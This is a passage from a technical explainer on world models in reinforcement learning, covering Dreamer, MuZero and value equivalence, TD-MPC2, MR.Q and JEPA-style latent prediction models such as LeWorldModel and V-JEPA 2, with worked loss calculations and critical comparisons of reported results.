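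Hafner and colleagues compared PlaNet, trained for 1,000 episodes, with D4PG, a strong model-free agent trained for 100,000. PlaNet beat D4PG on one of six simulated control tasks and came fairly close on four. On the remaining task, spinning an object with a robot finger, PlaNet scored 700 and D4PG scored 985.

### What each part of the loss does

DreamerV3, the third Dreamer agent, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, train its world model by minimising the sum of the following loss over all steps:

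L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 L_rep

L_pred = −ln p(xₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(rₜ | hₜ, zₜ) − ln p(cₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

L_dyn = max(1, KL[ sg(q) ‖ p ])

L_rep = max(1, KL[ q ‖ sg(p) ])

The prediction loss L_pred trains the model to reconstruct the image xₜ and to predict the reward rₜ and whether the episode continues (cₜ). The reconstruction term amounts to a squared error in the pixels.

The other two terms use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the posterior q differs from the prior p. It is zero if the image adds nothing to what the model already predicted. The operator sg, for "stop gradient", holds its argument fixed. The dynamics loss L_dyn therefore moves the prior towards the posterior, which trains the transition model. The representation loss L_rep moves the posterior towards the prior, which makes the codes easier to predict. L_rep has a smaller weight, which limits the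 pressure on the encoder to discard information just because it is unpredictable.

The max(1, …) removes this pressure when the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Hafner and colleagues use it to prevent codes that are trivial to predict but contain no information about the image. If a lamp beside the grid comes on at random half the time, recording its state adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats to the divergence, so the encoder can do this without penalty.

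In a very simple environment, this threshold can distort the predicted probabilities. Suppose the success of the move east is the only uncertain event, and the posterior identifies the outcome with certainty. If the model predicts success with probability p, the divergence is −ln p after a success and −ln(1 − p) after a failure. Both are below 1 when p is between about 0.37 and 0.63, so the threshold makes the average dynamics loss 1. At the true probability of 0.9, the average loss is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 1.13. Training would therefore favour a prediction near 50% for a move that succeeds 90% of the time. The distortion disappears in richer scenes if other uncertain details keep the divergence above 1.

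### Learning from imagined rollouts

The first Dreamer (2019) replaced PlaNet's search with a policy trained on trajectories predicted by the model, and DreamerV3 works this way too. An actor network chooses actions, and a critic network estimates the return from each latent state.

To train them, the algorithm encodes recorded observations and starts a 16-step rollout from each one. The actor supplies the actions, the prior supplies the next codes, and the reward predictor supplies the rewards. The algorithm then computes returns backwards, starting from the critic's estimate for the last imagined state. At each step it adds the predicted reward to a discounted mixture of the critic's estimate and the return already computed for the later steps. If the model predicts that the episode has ended, the algorithm adds no value from later steps.

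The critic learns to predict these returns. The actor makes an action more likely if its return was higher than the critic predicted and less likely if it was lower. A small bonus for random behaviour keeps the agent exploring. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions directly, and the new experience helps train all three networks further.

DreamerV3 uses a discount factor of 0.997. If the reward were the same at every step, about 95% of the discounted return would come after the 16 imagined steps. The agent's choices therefore depend heavily on the critic as well as on the predicted events.

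### DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023 preprint) reports results for the DreamerV3 agent on more than 150 tasks, all with the same settings. To handle rewards of widely varying sizes, the agent compresses large numbers with the function sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1,000 into about 6.9. DreamerV3 outperformed MuZero on 57 Atari games with a fraction of the computation. On a set of 3D navigation and memory tasks, it outperformed earlier agents that had taken ten times as many steps.

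DreamerV3 was also the first agent to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human demonstrations or a planned sequence of easier tasks. Getting a diamond requires obtaining 12 items in order, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent in the experiment found a diamond within 100 million steps, and training took nine days on one graphics processor. The researchers made the game easier in one respect, by shortening the time needed to break a block, because agents with random policies struggle to hold down a key for long enough.

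Dreamer 4 learns the diamond task without playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. They returned to Ha and Schmidhuber's approach of training the parts in stages. First, an autoencoder learns to reconstruct video frames from copies with random patches removed. Its weights then stay fixed, so the encoder cannot collapse to make prediction easier.

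Next, a transformer replaces the recurrent state-space model. Training mixes each frame's code with random noise, and the transformer learns to recover the clean code given the noisy code, the earlier frames and the actions. To predict a new frame, it turns pure noise into a code in four passes. Finally, the policy imitates the recorded players and then improves through imagined rollouts.

Dreamer 4 is the newest Dreamer agent listed on Hafner's website. In 1,000 test games of 60 minutes, it made an iron pickaxe, the last tool it needs before mining diamonds, 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. An agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model, made the pickaxe in 11% of games. The diamond results of DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4 are not directly comparable, because DreamerV3 could practise in the game and Dreamer 4 had to use ordinary mouse and keyboard controls.

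### Predicting images with IRIS and DIAMOND

Dreamer can continue a rollout without generating an image, but some other agents give their policies predicted images instead of latent states. IRIS (Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret, 2022) uses an autoencoder to convert each frame into a short sequence of discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary. A transformer predicts the next frame's tokens one at a time, along with the reward and whether the episode ends. A decoder then turns the tokens into an image for the policy. Hafner and colleagues report that DreamerV3 outperformed IRIS on 26 Atari games with about two hours of play per game.

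DIAMOND (2024) predicts the pixels of the next frame directly. It uses a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it over several steps, guided by recent frames and actions. It is designed to preserve small visual details that discrete tokens can lose. Zhu distinguishes models that predict observations, such as DIAMOND, from those that predict changes in a latent state.

### Large details and important details

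A calculation illustrates Murphy's objection that a pixel loss can favour the background over a small object that matters. Suppose a 64 × 64 black-and-white image contains a fireball of 2 × 2 pixels and a faint wall pattern that covers half the image. If the decoder leaves out the fireball and each of its pixels is wrong by 1, the squared error is 4. If it leaves out the wall pattern and each of those pixels is wrong by 0.1, the squared error is 2,048 × 0.01 ≈ 20. An encoder with room for only one of them would reduce the loss more by keeping the wall pattern. This problem arises only if the pattern changes, for example as the agent moves, because the decoder can learn a fixed pattern once and the code need not include it.

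Ha and Schmidhuber saw this problem in their own agents. In VizDoom, their autoencoder reproduced the detailed brick pattern on the walls but got the number of monsters wrong. In the racing game, it failed to reproduce the road tiles, which the agent is rewarded for visiting. Both agents still solved their tasks despite these errors.

A related criticism is that reconstruction makes a model reproduce unpredictable details, such as a lamp that blinks at random. According to the survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed predicting abstract representations instead of pixels to avoid this.

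Ha and Schmidhuber suggest training the autoencoder together with a model that predicts rewards, so that it encodes the parts of the image relevant to the task. They warn that the autoencoder might then need retraining for a new task. DreamerV3 learns from both image reconstruction and reward prediction. To test which mattered more, Hafner et al. stopped either the image loss or the reward and value losses from shaping the latent state on 14 tasks. Performance depended mainly on the image loss.

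This is good evidence that reconstruction teaches features useful for control, but the test did not include alternatives such as contrastive losses. In the experiments described earlier, DeepMDP's latent prediction and deep bisimulation for control both did better than reconstruction. But DreamerV3 matched a specialised agent on ProcGen, a set of games with randomised levels and visual distractions. Reconstruction therefore seems to work despite some irrelevant detail, and how much it hurts performance probably depends on how much of the image is irrelevant and how much information the code can hold.

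Larger models and better image losses may also help. Dreamer 4's autoencoder has 400 million parameters, and its loss adds a measure of perceptual similarity to the squared pixel error. But neither change gives the encoder information about which objects affect the task.

### What a decoded picture shows

Decoded rollouts can reveal errors that are hard to find in a list of numbers. Anyone who knows VizDoom can look at the pictures and recognise the vanishing fireballs as a mistake. Hafner and colleagues went further with Dreamer 4 and had a person play Minecraft inside the model, where the player could try any action and see what the model predicted.

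In Dreamer 4, the player completed 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall and riding a boat, compared with only 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis often added large structures that nobody had built. In Dreamer 4, however, inventory items were sometimes unclear or changed over time, and the model could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play to keep the world consistent.

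These tests check the model's predictions, but not which of them the policy uses. In Dreamer, the actor receives the latent state, not the decoded image. The decoder receives the same state, but the two may use different parts of it. Suppose the latent state consists of two numbers, u and v. The decoder reconstructs the image from u alone, while the actor turns left if u + v is positive and right otherwise. Changing v can then reverse the agent's action without changing the decoded image. The model might keep v because it helps predict the reward.

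In Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent, the decoder reconstructs the current frame from the current latent code alone, but the controller also receives the recurrent network's hidden state. The reconstruction therefore omits information that makes a large difference to the driving. Decoding the predicted next frame would show some of that information, but not necessarily all of it.

A decoder can also make a poor prediction look convincing. It learns to reconstruct images from the codes of real images, but in a rollout it receives codes that the model has predicted. Ha and Schmidhuber note that keeping the codes close to a Gaussian makes their model more robust to unrealistic codes. This is useful for training, but it may also let a faulty latent state produce a normal-looking picture. Wang and colleagues warn that a robot's model can generate plausible video in which physical contact is wrong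 or objects disappear.

Even accurate images of imagined futures don't fully explain the agent's choices. Each video shows only one sampled future, so a person needs to watch many to judge how likely an outcome is. The agent also relies on the critic's estimate of the reward after the last imagined step, which is a number with no accompanying images.

In IRIS and DIAMOND, the policy acts on the generated images, so a person can see everything that the model passes to the policy at each step. To find out which pixels affect the policy's choice, the person would still have to change part of the image and check whether the action changes.

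## World models trained to predict reward and value

Some researchers argue that a world model only has to be accurate about what affects the agent's decisions. Their models predict rewards and values and have no decoder, so training doesn't require the latent state to represent the whole scene.

### The case for leaving things out

Every model has limited capacity. In the earlier calculation, a model trained with a pixel loss used its capacity to encode a faint wall pattern instead of a fireball. A loss on predicted value favours encoding the fireball, because the wall pattern has no effect on future rewards.

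The same argument applies to transitions. Suppose one machine gives a player a ticket worth 10 with probability 0.4 and a worthless ticket otherwise, and a second always gives a ticket worth 3. A model that can predict only one outcome per action, and must match the most frequent one, predicts a worthless ticket from the first machine, so the player chooses the second. A model of the same size trained on value can predict a ticket worth 4 from the first machine. The machine never gives such a ticket, but 4 is the correct average, so the player correctly chooses the first machine.

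Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting a model to observed transitions, can select a model that gives wrong values even when another model of the same capacity gives exactly the right ones. They also tested models in two small environments, limiting capacity by forcing every transition distribution to be a combination of the same few distributions. Models trained on value led to better policies than maximum-likelihood models in every setting they report, especially when the limit was tight. For this training they supplied true value functions, which an agent would normally have to estimate.

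### How MuZero plans

MuZero is the best-known agent of this kind. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, played Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by searching through future positions with the exact rules of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced the rules with three neural networks:

- The representation function h is the encoder. It turns the observations so far into a latent state z₀.
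- The dynamics function g is the transition model. It takes a latent state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next latent state.
- The prediction function f takes a latent state and outputs a policy and a value.

Before each move, MuZero encodes the current situation and builds a tree of possible futures from it. One simulation adds one latent state to the tree:

1. Starting from z₀, the search follows the action with the highest score at each latent state until it reaches an action it has not tried there.
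2. It applies g to predict the reward and the new latent state, and f to predict the policy and value at that state.
3. It works back along the path and updates the average return of each action, using the predicted rewards and the discounted value of the new state.

For the numbers of simulations used in practice, the score of an action a is approximately:

Q(a) + 1.25 × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the action's average return so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and P(a) is its probability under the predicted policy. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, and N is the sum of these counts over all actions in that latent state. Suppose the search has tried one action 15 times, with Q = 0.6 and P = 0.5, and another once, with Q = 0.5 and P = 0.3. Their scores are about 0.76 and 1.25, so the search tries the second action next, although its average return is lower.

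MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games, then favours the actions the search tried most often. The search is given the legal moves for the current position but not for later ones, and it can continue past the end of the game. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns to avoid moves that never occur in its training data.

### How MuZero learns

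For training, MuZero takes a recorded sequence of play, encodes the situation at the start, and applies the dynamics function to the next five real actions. The loss adds up three errors at every step k, along with a small penalty on large network weights:

Σ [ error in reward + error in value + error in policy ], summed over k = 0, …, 5

The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the final result in board games. In Atari, it is the sum of the next few discounted rewards and the search's discounted value estimate for a later state. The policy target is the proportion of simulations in which the search chose each action. Since search usually improves on the network's first guess, the network learns to predict better moves, which improves later searches.

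MuZero's loss has no term that compares the latent state predicted after three steps with the encoding of the observation three steps later. The two vectors can be completely different as long as they lead to the same predictions. Schrittwieser and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage, since the agent can "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning".

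MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. On 57 Atari games its median score was 2,041% of human level, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with a perfect simulator for up to 10 seconds per move, although training had used searches of about 0.1 seconds. In Atari, performance stopped improving at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect this is because the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

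### Value equivalence

Grimm and colleagues give a formal condition for a model to be good enough. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the Bellman operator T_π computes:

(T_π v)(s) = Σ π(a | s) [ R(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′) ]

The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over next states. This is one sweep of value iteration, except that the actions come from π instead of a maximum. A model with its own rewards and transition probabilities has its own operator, T̃_π. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if:

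T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱

Value equivalence ranges from a very loose condition to a complete description of the environment, depending on the sets of policies and functions chosen. On the four-cell grid, a model assigns four probabilities to the possible results of each move. If the rewards are correct, requiring the right average for one function v gives one equation for these four probabilities, which many wrong values also satisfy. Each further function adds an equation, unless it is a linear combination of the earlier ones. With four linearly independent functions and policies that cover every action, only the true probabilities satisfy all the equations.

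### The same values from different transitions

A model of the four-cell grid could swap the outcomes of two moves from C and be correct otherwise. In the real grid, moving north from C leads to A and moving east leads to B, but in this model north leads to B and east leads to A.

With the original reward of −1 per move, A and B both have an optimal value of −1. Swapping them does not change the value of a move from C, which is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9. The swapped model is therefore value equivalent to the grid for all policies and the optimal value function V∗. Value iteration starting from zero gives A and B equal values after every sweep, so it gives the same results in both models. An agent that plans with the swapped model acts optimally, as long as it observes its real position after each move.

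Now suppose A floods and every move from A gives a reward of −5. Both models receive the correct new rewards. The best value of A falls to −5, while B stays at −1.

| Reward function | Move from C | Q-value in the real grid | Q-value in the swapped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | North | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| Original | East | −1.9 | −1.9 |
| A flooded | North | −5.5 | −1.9 |
| A flooded | East | −1.9 | −5.5 |

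Planning with the swapped model now selects north, which takes the agent straight into the flooded cell. The model's transitions were wrong from the beginning, but the error did not show under the first reward function.

MuZero's training would detect this particular swap, even with the original reward. After moving north from C, the agent should go east, but the swapped model predicts a latent state in which the agent should go north. Grimm and colleagues suggest that predicting policies as well as values may help explain why MuZero outperforms earlier agents with similar models.

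### How many policies the model must cover

A later paper, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), drops the set of functions and requires only that the model give the correct value function for every policy in Π. If Π contains all deterministic policies, any optimal policy in the model is also optimal in the environment. The swapped model fails this test. Under a policy that goes north from C and east from both A and B, the agent reaches the goal in the environment, but the swapped model predicts that the agent gets stuck against the wall in B.

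Even this stricter condition permits false transitions. Grimm and colleagues trained such models on a grid with four rooms, and one of them predicted many diagonal moves that are impossible in the real grid. Its errors balanced out, so every policy had the same values in the model as in the real grid. A model may also predict anything about a feature that never affects the values, such as the lamp beside the grid.

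MuZero has a weaker guarantee. Using a simplified version of its loss and a smoothness assumption, Grimm and colleagues prove that a small loss limits the value error for the agent's current policy. Guaranteeing optimal planning requires covering all deterministic policies, because an omitted policy may be the only optimal one and the model may undervalue it. Grimm and colleagues also added a loss for the values of the agent's past policies, which somewhat improved MuZero's median Atari score.

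### Comparison with homomorphisms

A third ticket machine always gives a ticket worth 4, which is also the average from the first machine. A model trained only on reward and value can merge the first and third machines into one latent state. An MDP homomorphism must keep them separate, because tickets worth 0, 4 and 10 bring different rewards when the player cashes them in. The tickets therefore belong to different abstract states, and the two machines lead to those states with different probabilities.

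Value equivalence becomes the homomorphism's condition on transitions between abstract states if the set of functions is large enough. The set is large enough if it includes, for each abstract state, a function that is 1 on the original states that map to it and 0 everywhere else. The expected value of this function after an action is the probability of reaching that abstract state, so the model has to get every such probability right. A condition on one value function fixes only an average over these transitions.

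The stricter condition helps when rewards change. If the ticket worth 10 drops to 5, the first machine is worth 2 on average and the third is still worth 4. An abstract MDP still contains the 0.4 chance of getting the ticket, so it needs only the ticket's new value. A model that has merged the machines has lost that information and needs to learn from new experience.

However, MuZero also separates some states that a homomorphism would merge. A homomorphism can map A and B on the grid to the same abstract state by renaming their actions. MuZero predicts a policy over the original actions, so it needs different latent states to choose east in A and north in B.

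### TD-MPC2 and latent consistency

Hansen, Su and Wang (2023), in *TD-MPC2*, apply a similar approach to simulated robots, whose actions are continuous. They argue that predicting raw observations far into the future is difficult and doesn't necessarily lead to good control. Their agent has an encoder h, a transition model d, a reward predictor, a value network Q and a policy network that suggests actions. Training unrolls the model over a few recorded steps and adds three errors at each one:

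‖d(zₜ, aₜ) − sg(h(sₜ₊₁))‖² + reward error + value error

The first term, which MuZero lacks, requires the predicted latent state to match the encoding of the next observation. This is the action-equivariance condition written as a loss. On the grid, the model would have to predict A's code after a move north from C, so the swap would raise the loss directly. The encoder still does not have to represent a lamp that blinks at random.

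TD-MPC2 searches for each action much as PlaNet does, but it takes some of the candidate action sequences from its policy network and adds the value of the last latent state to each sequence's score.

The final value lets the agent plan over a short horizon. From s₁ on the three-state chain, the reward is three moves away, so a planner that looks two moves ahead and counts only rewards gives every plan a score of 0. If it also adds the value of the last state, moving down twice scores 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, which is the correct value of s₁.

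With the same settings across 104 control tasks, TD-MPC2 learned from less data and scored higher than DreamerV3 and a standard model-free agent. Hansen and colleagues also trained one agent with 317 million parameters on 80 tasks. A later section covers the accuracy of MuZero's and TD-MPC2's models.

### Learning from a model without planning

An agent may not need rollouts at all to benefit from learning a model. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) suggest that the main benefit is the representation the model produces. Their agent, MR.Q, learns to predict rewards, the next latent state and the end of the episode, but it never uses these predictions to choose actions. Instead, a value network and a policy network take the learned representation as input and train with ordinary model-free methods.

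The theory behind MR.Q starts with the case where values are a weighted sum of features. Planning with a linear model and learning values directly from experience then give the same answer. For example, suppose there is one feature, always equal to 1, and the reward is always 1. With γ = 0.9, the model-based calculation adds up 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The model-free calculation solves w = 1 + 0.9w for the weight w, which also gives 10. Real values are rarely this simple, so MR.Q computes them with a neural network. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if the codes satisfy the conditions for an MDP homomorphism, they can still represent the correct values of any policy that depends only on the codes.

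MR.Q was tested on 118 environments with the same settings throughout. It scored highest on both versions of the DeepMind Control Suite (DMC), a set of simulated robot tasks, ahead of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3. DreamerV3 did better on Atari, but with 40 times as many parameters. The table shows how MR.Q's average score changed when the predictive losses were removed, and when they covered only one step ahead.

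| Benchmark | Scale | No predictive losses | One-step predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym locomotion | 1 = the model-free agent TD3 | −0.56 | +0.07 |
| DMC, state variables | 1 = maximum reward | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| DMC, images | 1 = maximum reward | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Atari | 1 = human level | −0.78 | −0.33 |

The predictive losses help on every benchmark, even though the agent never plans. Predicting several steps clearly matters only in Atari.

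Acharjee and Ravindran (2026), in *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics*, reach a similar conclusion with an agent called ULD. Its losses and theory closely follow those of MR.Q and, like MR.Q, it acts without planning. On 80 environments, ULD did about as well as the best specialised agents. They claim that it beats DreamerV3 on Atari, but DreamerV3 has the higher normalised score in their summary table, 1.00 to 0.94. They did not compare ULD with MR.Q, so it is unclear whether ULD improves on it.

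Planning may still be useful despite these results. A trained MuZero plays Atari well with a single simulation, which means it just follows its policy network, but that network learned from the results of earlier searches. In Ms. Pac-Man, agents that searched more during training learned faster. Fujimoto and colleagues accept that a reliable benefit from planning may appear only in harder problems, such as Go. Acharjee and Ravindran say their agent does not address tasks that need long-horizon reasoning.

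### New goals

The main drawback of this approach, as the flooded cell shows, is that MuZero's latent state may already have lost the information that a new goal requires. With van der Pol and colleagues' contrastive model, a user can choose a new goal and rerun value iteration without more training.

Grimm and colleagues address this by choosing the policies and functions according to how the agent will use the model. A developer who expects several tasks can include value functions for all of them. However, each addition limits what the model can leave out, so the saving is greatest when the future tasks are few and known in advance. Defenders can also point out that a reconstruction model with limited capacity loses information too, and may lose the fireball.

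TD-MPC2 learns a vector for each task and feeds it to all five networks, so the encoder can give the same observation different codes in different tasks. For a new task, developers can start from the vector of a similar task and continue training. This assumes less than reusing the old model unchanged, but it requires new data.

### What a person can read from the model

MuZero's search tree shows which action sequences the agent considered and the rewards and values it predicted for them. In chess, a person can replay those moves on a board to see which positions they lead to, but this doesn't show whether the latent states represent those positions. A kitchen robot's plan can't be replayed this way because there are no exact rules for working out the result of each action.

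False transitions make inspection even harder. If a person managed to decode a rollout and found an impossible diagonal move, it might be a dangerous mistake or a harmless error that value equivalence allows. The training loss is the same for a true prediction and a false one if both have the same consequences for reward, value and policy. The argument for value equivalence concerns planning performance, so it does not resolve this problem.

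TD-MPC2's consistency loss makes predicted codes somewhat easier to inspect. It trains them to match the codes of real observations, so a person can look up the recorded observation whose code is closest to a predicted one. The match may still be misleading if the encoder gives similar codes to situations that differ in ways the person cares about. With MR.Q, even an accurate rollout would not show the agent's plan, because the policy chooses actions without using the transition model.

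## World models trained to predict their own latent states

TD-MPC2 learns its latent state partly by predicting the encoding of the next observation. Some researchers think a world model can learn from this task alone, without predicting pixels or rewards. LeCun proposed this approach in 2022 as the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). According to *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025), a JEPA predicts the encoding of one view of the data from the encoding of another, and uses some safeguard to keep the encodings from becoming degenerate. In a world model, the two views are the observations before and after an action.

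*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that predicts pixels must predict the position of every blade of grass in a field. A JEPA can leave the grass out of its representation and encode only the path of an object moving across the field. A JEPA also learns from recordings without rewards, so nobody has to choose a task beforehand.

### The shared objective

Let E be the encoder and f the transition model. For a step from observation x to x′ under action a, the loss is:

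‖f(E(x), a) − E(x′)‖² + λΩ

The first term is the error in the predicted latent state. Ω is any term that prevents collapse, and λ is its weight. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) uses this general form to cover many kinds of model, since Ω can be a contrastive, reconstruction or reward loss.

In a deterministic environment, the first term is zero at every step exactly when the action-equivariance condition holds, so JEPA world models are trained toward the same condition as the learned homomorphisms of van der Pol and colleagues. A homomorphism must also preserve rewards, whereas a JEPA has only Ω to prevent it from mapping different states to the same latent state.

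In the four-cell grid, suppose the agent can leave G again, as in recordings made before anyone has chosen a goal, and the code represents only the agent's column, west or east. Moving east always leads to the east column, moving west always leads to the west column, and moving north or south does not change the column. The model therefore predicts every next code perfectly, but it cannot distinguish G from B. If the goal were at G, a homomorphism would have to separate the two cells because their rewards differ.

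### Ways to prevent collapse

Contrastive models use negatives, whose choice strongly affects what the code contains, as the earlier experiments with immovable objects showed.

Another solution is to use a pretrained encoder and keep it fixed. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses DINOv2, a vision model trained on more than 100 million images, and trains only the transition model. The encoder can't collapse because it never changes. However, the transition model can use only what DINOv2 captures, and it has to predict those features whether or not they matter for control.

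V-JEPA 2 keeps two copies of the encoder during its initial training. One learns from the prediction error, and the other supplies the targets. The second copy's weights are a slowly moving average of the first's, and a stop-gradient prevents the loss from changing the targets directly. This procedure usually keeps the encoder from giving every input the same representation, even though doing so would still produce zero error. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) point out in *LeWorldModel* that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined objective, which makes it hard to analyse.

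A loss can also constrain the statistics of the codes. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLDM, a model whose loss penalises coordinates that vary too little and pairs of coordinates that are correlated. The loss also trains the model to infer the action between two codes. In the version that Maes and colleagues tested, it has seven terms and six weights to tune.

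Checks on variance and correlation can miss a partial collapse. Suppose a code has two coordinates, u and (u² − 1)/√2, where u is a standard Gaussian variable. Both have variance 1 and their correlation is zero, but the second adds no information because u determines it. Balestriero and LeCun list such degenerate solutions among the faults of existing safeguards against collapse, along with heavy computation, sensitivity to settings and a lack of theory.

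### Regularising codes towards a Gaussian

LeJEPA instead pushes the whole distribution of codes towards an isotropic Gaussian, in which every direction has the same variance and the coordinates are independent. It argues that unequal variances are risky when nobody knows which quantity a later user will want a probe to predict from the codes. With independent noise in the measurements, the total variance of a linear probe's weights is proportional to the sum of 1/variance over the coordinates. Two coordinates with variance 1 give a sum of 2, while variances of 1.9 and 0.1 give about 10.5, which makes the total variance of the weights about five times as large. Balestriero and LeCun extend the analysis to two kinds of nonlinear probe and prove that the isotropic Gaussian is the unique optimum for both. These theorems concern reading information from codes and don't show that Gaussian codes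 make actions easier to predict or plans better.

Comparing distributions directly in hundreds of dimensions is impractical. The regulariser, SIGReg, therefore works with one dimension at a time:

1. It picks many random directions and projects every code in the batch onto each, which gives a list of numbers h₁, …, h_N per direction.
2. For a range of frequencies t, it computes C(t), the average of cos(thₙ), and S(t), the average of sin(thₙ). A standard Gaussian would give e^(−t²/2) and 0.
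3. It adds up the squared differences over the frequencies, with weights w(t), and averages the result over all directions:

T = ∫ w(t) [ (C(t) − e^(−t²/2))² + S(t)² ] dt

A theorem by Cramér and Wold justifies the projections because it implies that a distribution is an isotropic Gaussian if its projection onto every direction is a standard Gaussian.

A collapsed encoder always incurs this penalty. If all the codes are the same, every hₙ is the same, so C(t)² + S(t)² = 1. At t = 2, where the Gaussian value is 0.135, the bracket is at least (1 − 0.135)² ≈ 0.75, whichever code the encoder outputs. The regulariser also penalises the example with u and (u² − 1)/√2, because the second coordinate isn't Gaussian.

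Training may not produce the isotropic Gaussian codes that the regulariser targets. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (Das and Chaudhari, 2026) reports that LeJEPA's codes are not isotropic. The prediction loss conflicts with the regulariser because it links a code's length to its direction, and the two are independent in an isotropic Gaussian. The paper's alternative, PolarReg, constrains lengths and directions separately without requiring independence. On ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, it matched LeJEPA's accuracy with 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. These tests used still images, so a world model might not benefit as much.

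### LeWorldModel

LeWorldModel applies LeJEPA's regulariser to a model that takes actions as input. It trains the encoder and transition model together from pixels, using only the two loss terms, with λ = 0.1 and 1,024 random directions. The encoder turns each 224 × 224 image into a code of 192 numbers. On tasks where motion matters, the transition model receives the last three codes. The whole model has 15 million parameters and trains on one GPU in a few hours.

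The user specifies a goal with an image, which the model encodes as z_g. The agent searches for actions with the cross-entropy method, as PlaNet does, but it scores each action sequence by the squared distance between the last predicted code and z_g rather than by the sum of predicted rewards. In each round, it tries 300 sequences of five predicted steps, which cover 25 steps in the environment, and keeps the best 30. After 10 to 30 rounds, depending on the task, the agent carries out the whole plan before planning again.

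Maes and colleagues compared LeWorldModel with DINO-WM and PLDM on Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into a target position. All three models learned from 20,000 expert recordings. LeWorldModel reached 96% of the goals, DINO-WM 92% and PLDM 78%. LeWorldModel also did best on Reacher, which uses a two-joint arm. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm, and both other models were better in a simple two-room environment. LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, which represents each image with about 200 times as many vectors.

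The Push-T result should be treated with some caution because there were only 50 test cases, so LeWorldModel's lead over DINO-WM is about two cases. Each goal came from 25 steps after the starting point in the same recording, so the tests stayed close to familiar behaviour. Dropout and the choice of planner mattered about as much as the loss. Without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, LeWorldModel's success rate fell to 78%, the same as PLDM's. With a gradient-based planner called Adam, LeWorldModel scored 84% and PLDM 80%.

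Maes and colleagues also tested how the model responds to impossible events. When an object suddenly jumped to a random place, the prediction error rose significantly in all three environments. A sudden change of colour had a weaker effect that was not significant. The model therefore tracks position to some extent, but in separate tests, described in the next section, its rollouts soon became inaccurate even in simple environments.

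### Planning with larger pretrained encoders

DINO-WM uses a similar search, but its latent state has a separate vector for each image patch. Zhou and colleagues trained it on recorded trajectories and tested it on 50 pairs of starting points and goals per environment. They also trained three earlier models on the same data, without rewards, and planned with them. The table gives the percentage of goals reached.

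| Model | Maze | Room with a wall | Robot arm | Push-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 98 | 96 | 92 | 90 |
| DreamerV3 | 100 | 100 | 64 | 30 |
| IRIS | 74 | 4 | 18 | 32 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

TD-MPC2 has the same kind of prediction loss as a JEPA, but it normally relies on rewards to shape its codes. Zhou and colleagues attribute its failure to the lack of rewards. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well TD-MPC2 works as designed, but it shows how much depends on Ω.

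When Zhou and colleagues replaced the patches with a single DINO vector for the whole image, success on Push-T fell from 90% to 44%. They suggest that a single vector loses spatial detail. But LeWorldModel also uses a single vector and does well on Push-T, so the problem may be that DINO's vector was not trained for control. DINO-WM succeeded 82% of the time in rooms with walls and doors in new places, but only 34% of the time when pushing objects with new shapes.

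V-JEPA 2 extends this approach to real robots. Its encoder has up to a billion parameters and learns from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting the codes of hidden patches. Assran and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train a 300-million-parameter transition model on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, including failed attempts. In two laboratories absent from the data, the agent moved the arm to within 4 cm of the position shown in a goal image in each of three reaching tests. It could also pick up and place objects, but a person had to supply two intermediate images, one of the robot grasping the object and one of the object near its destination. Later work has used probes to study what the encoder represents about physics.

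### One model for many goals

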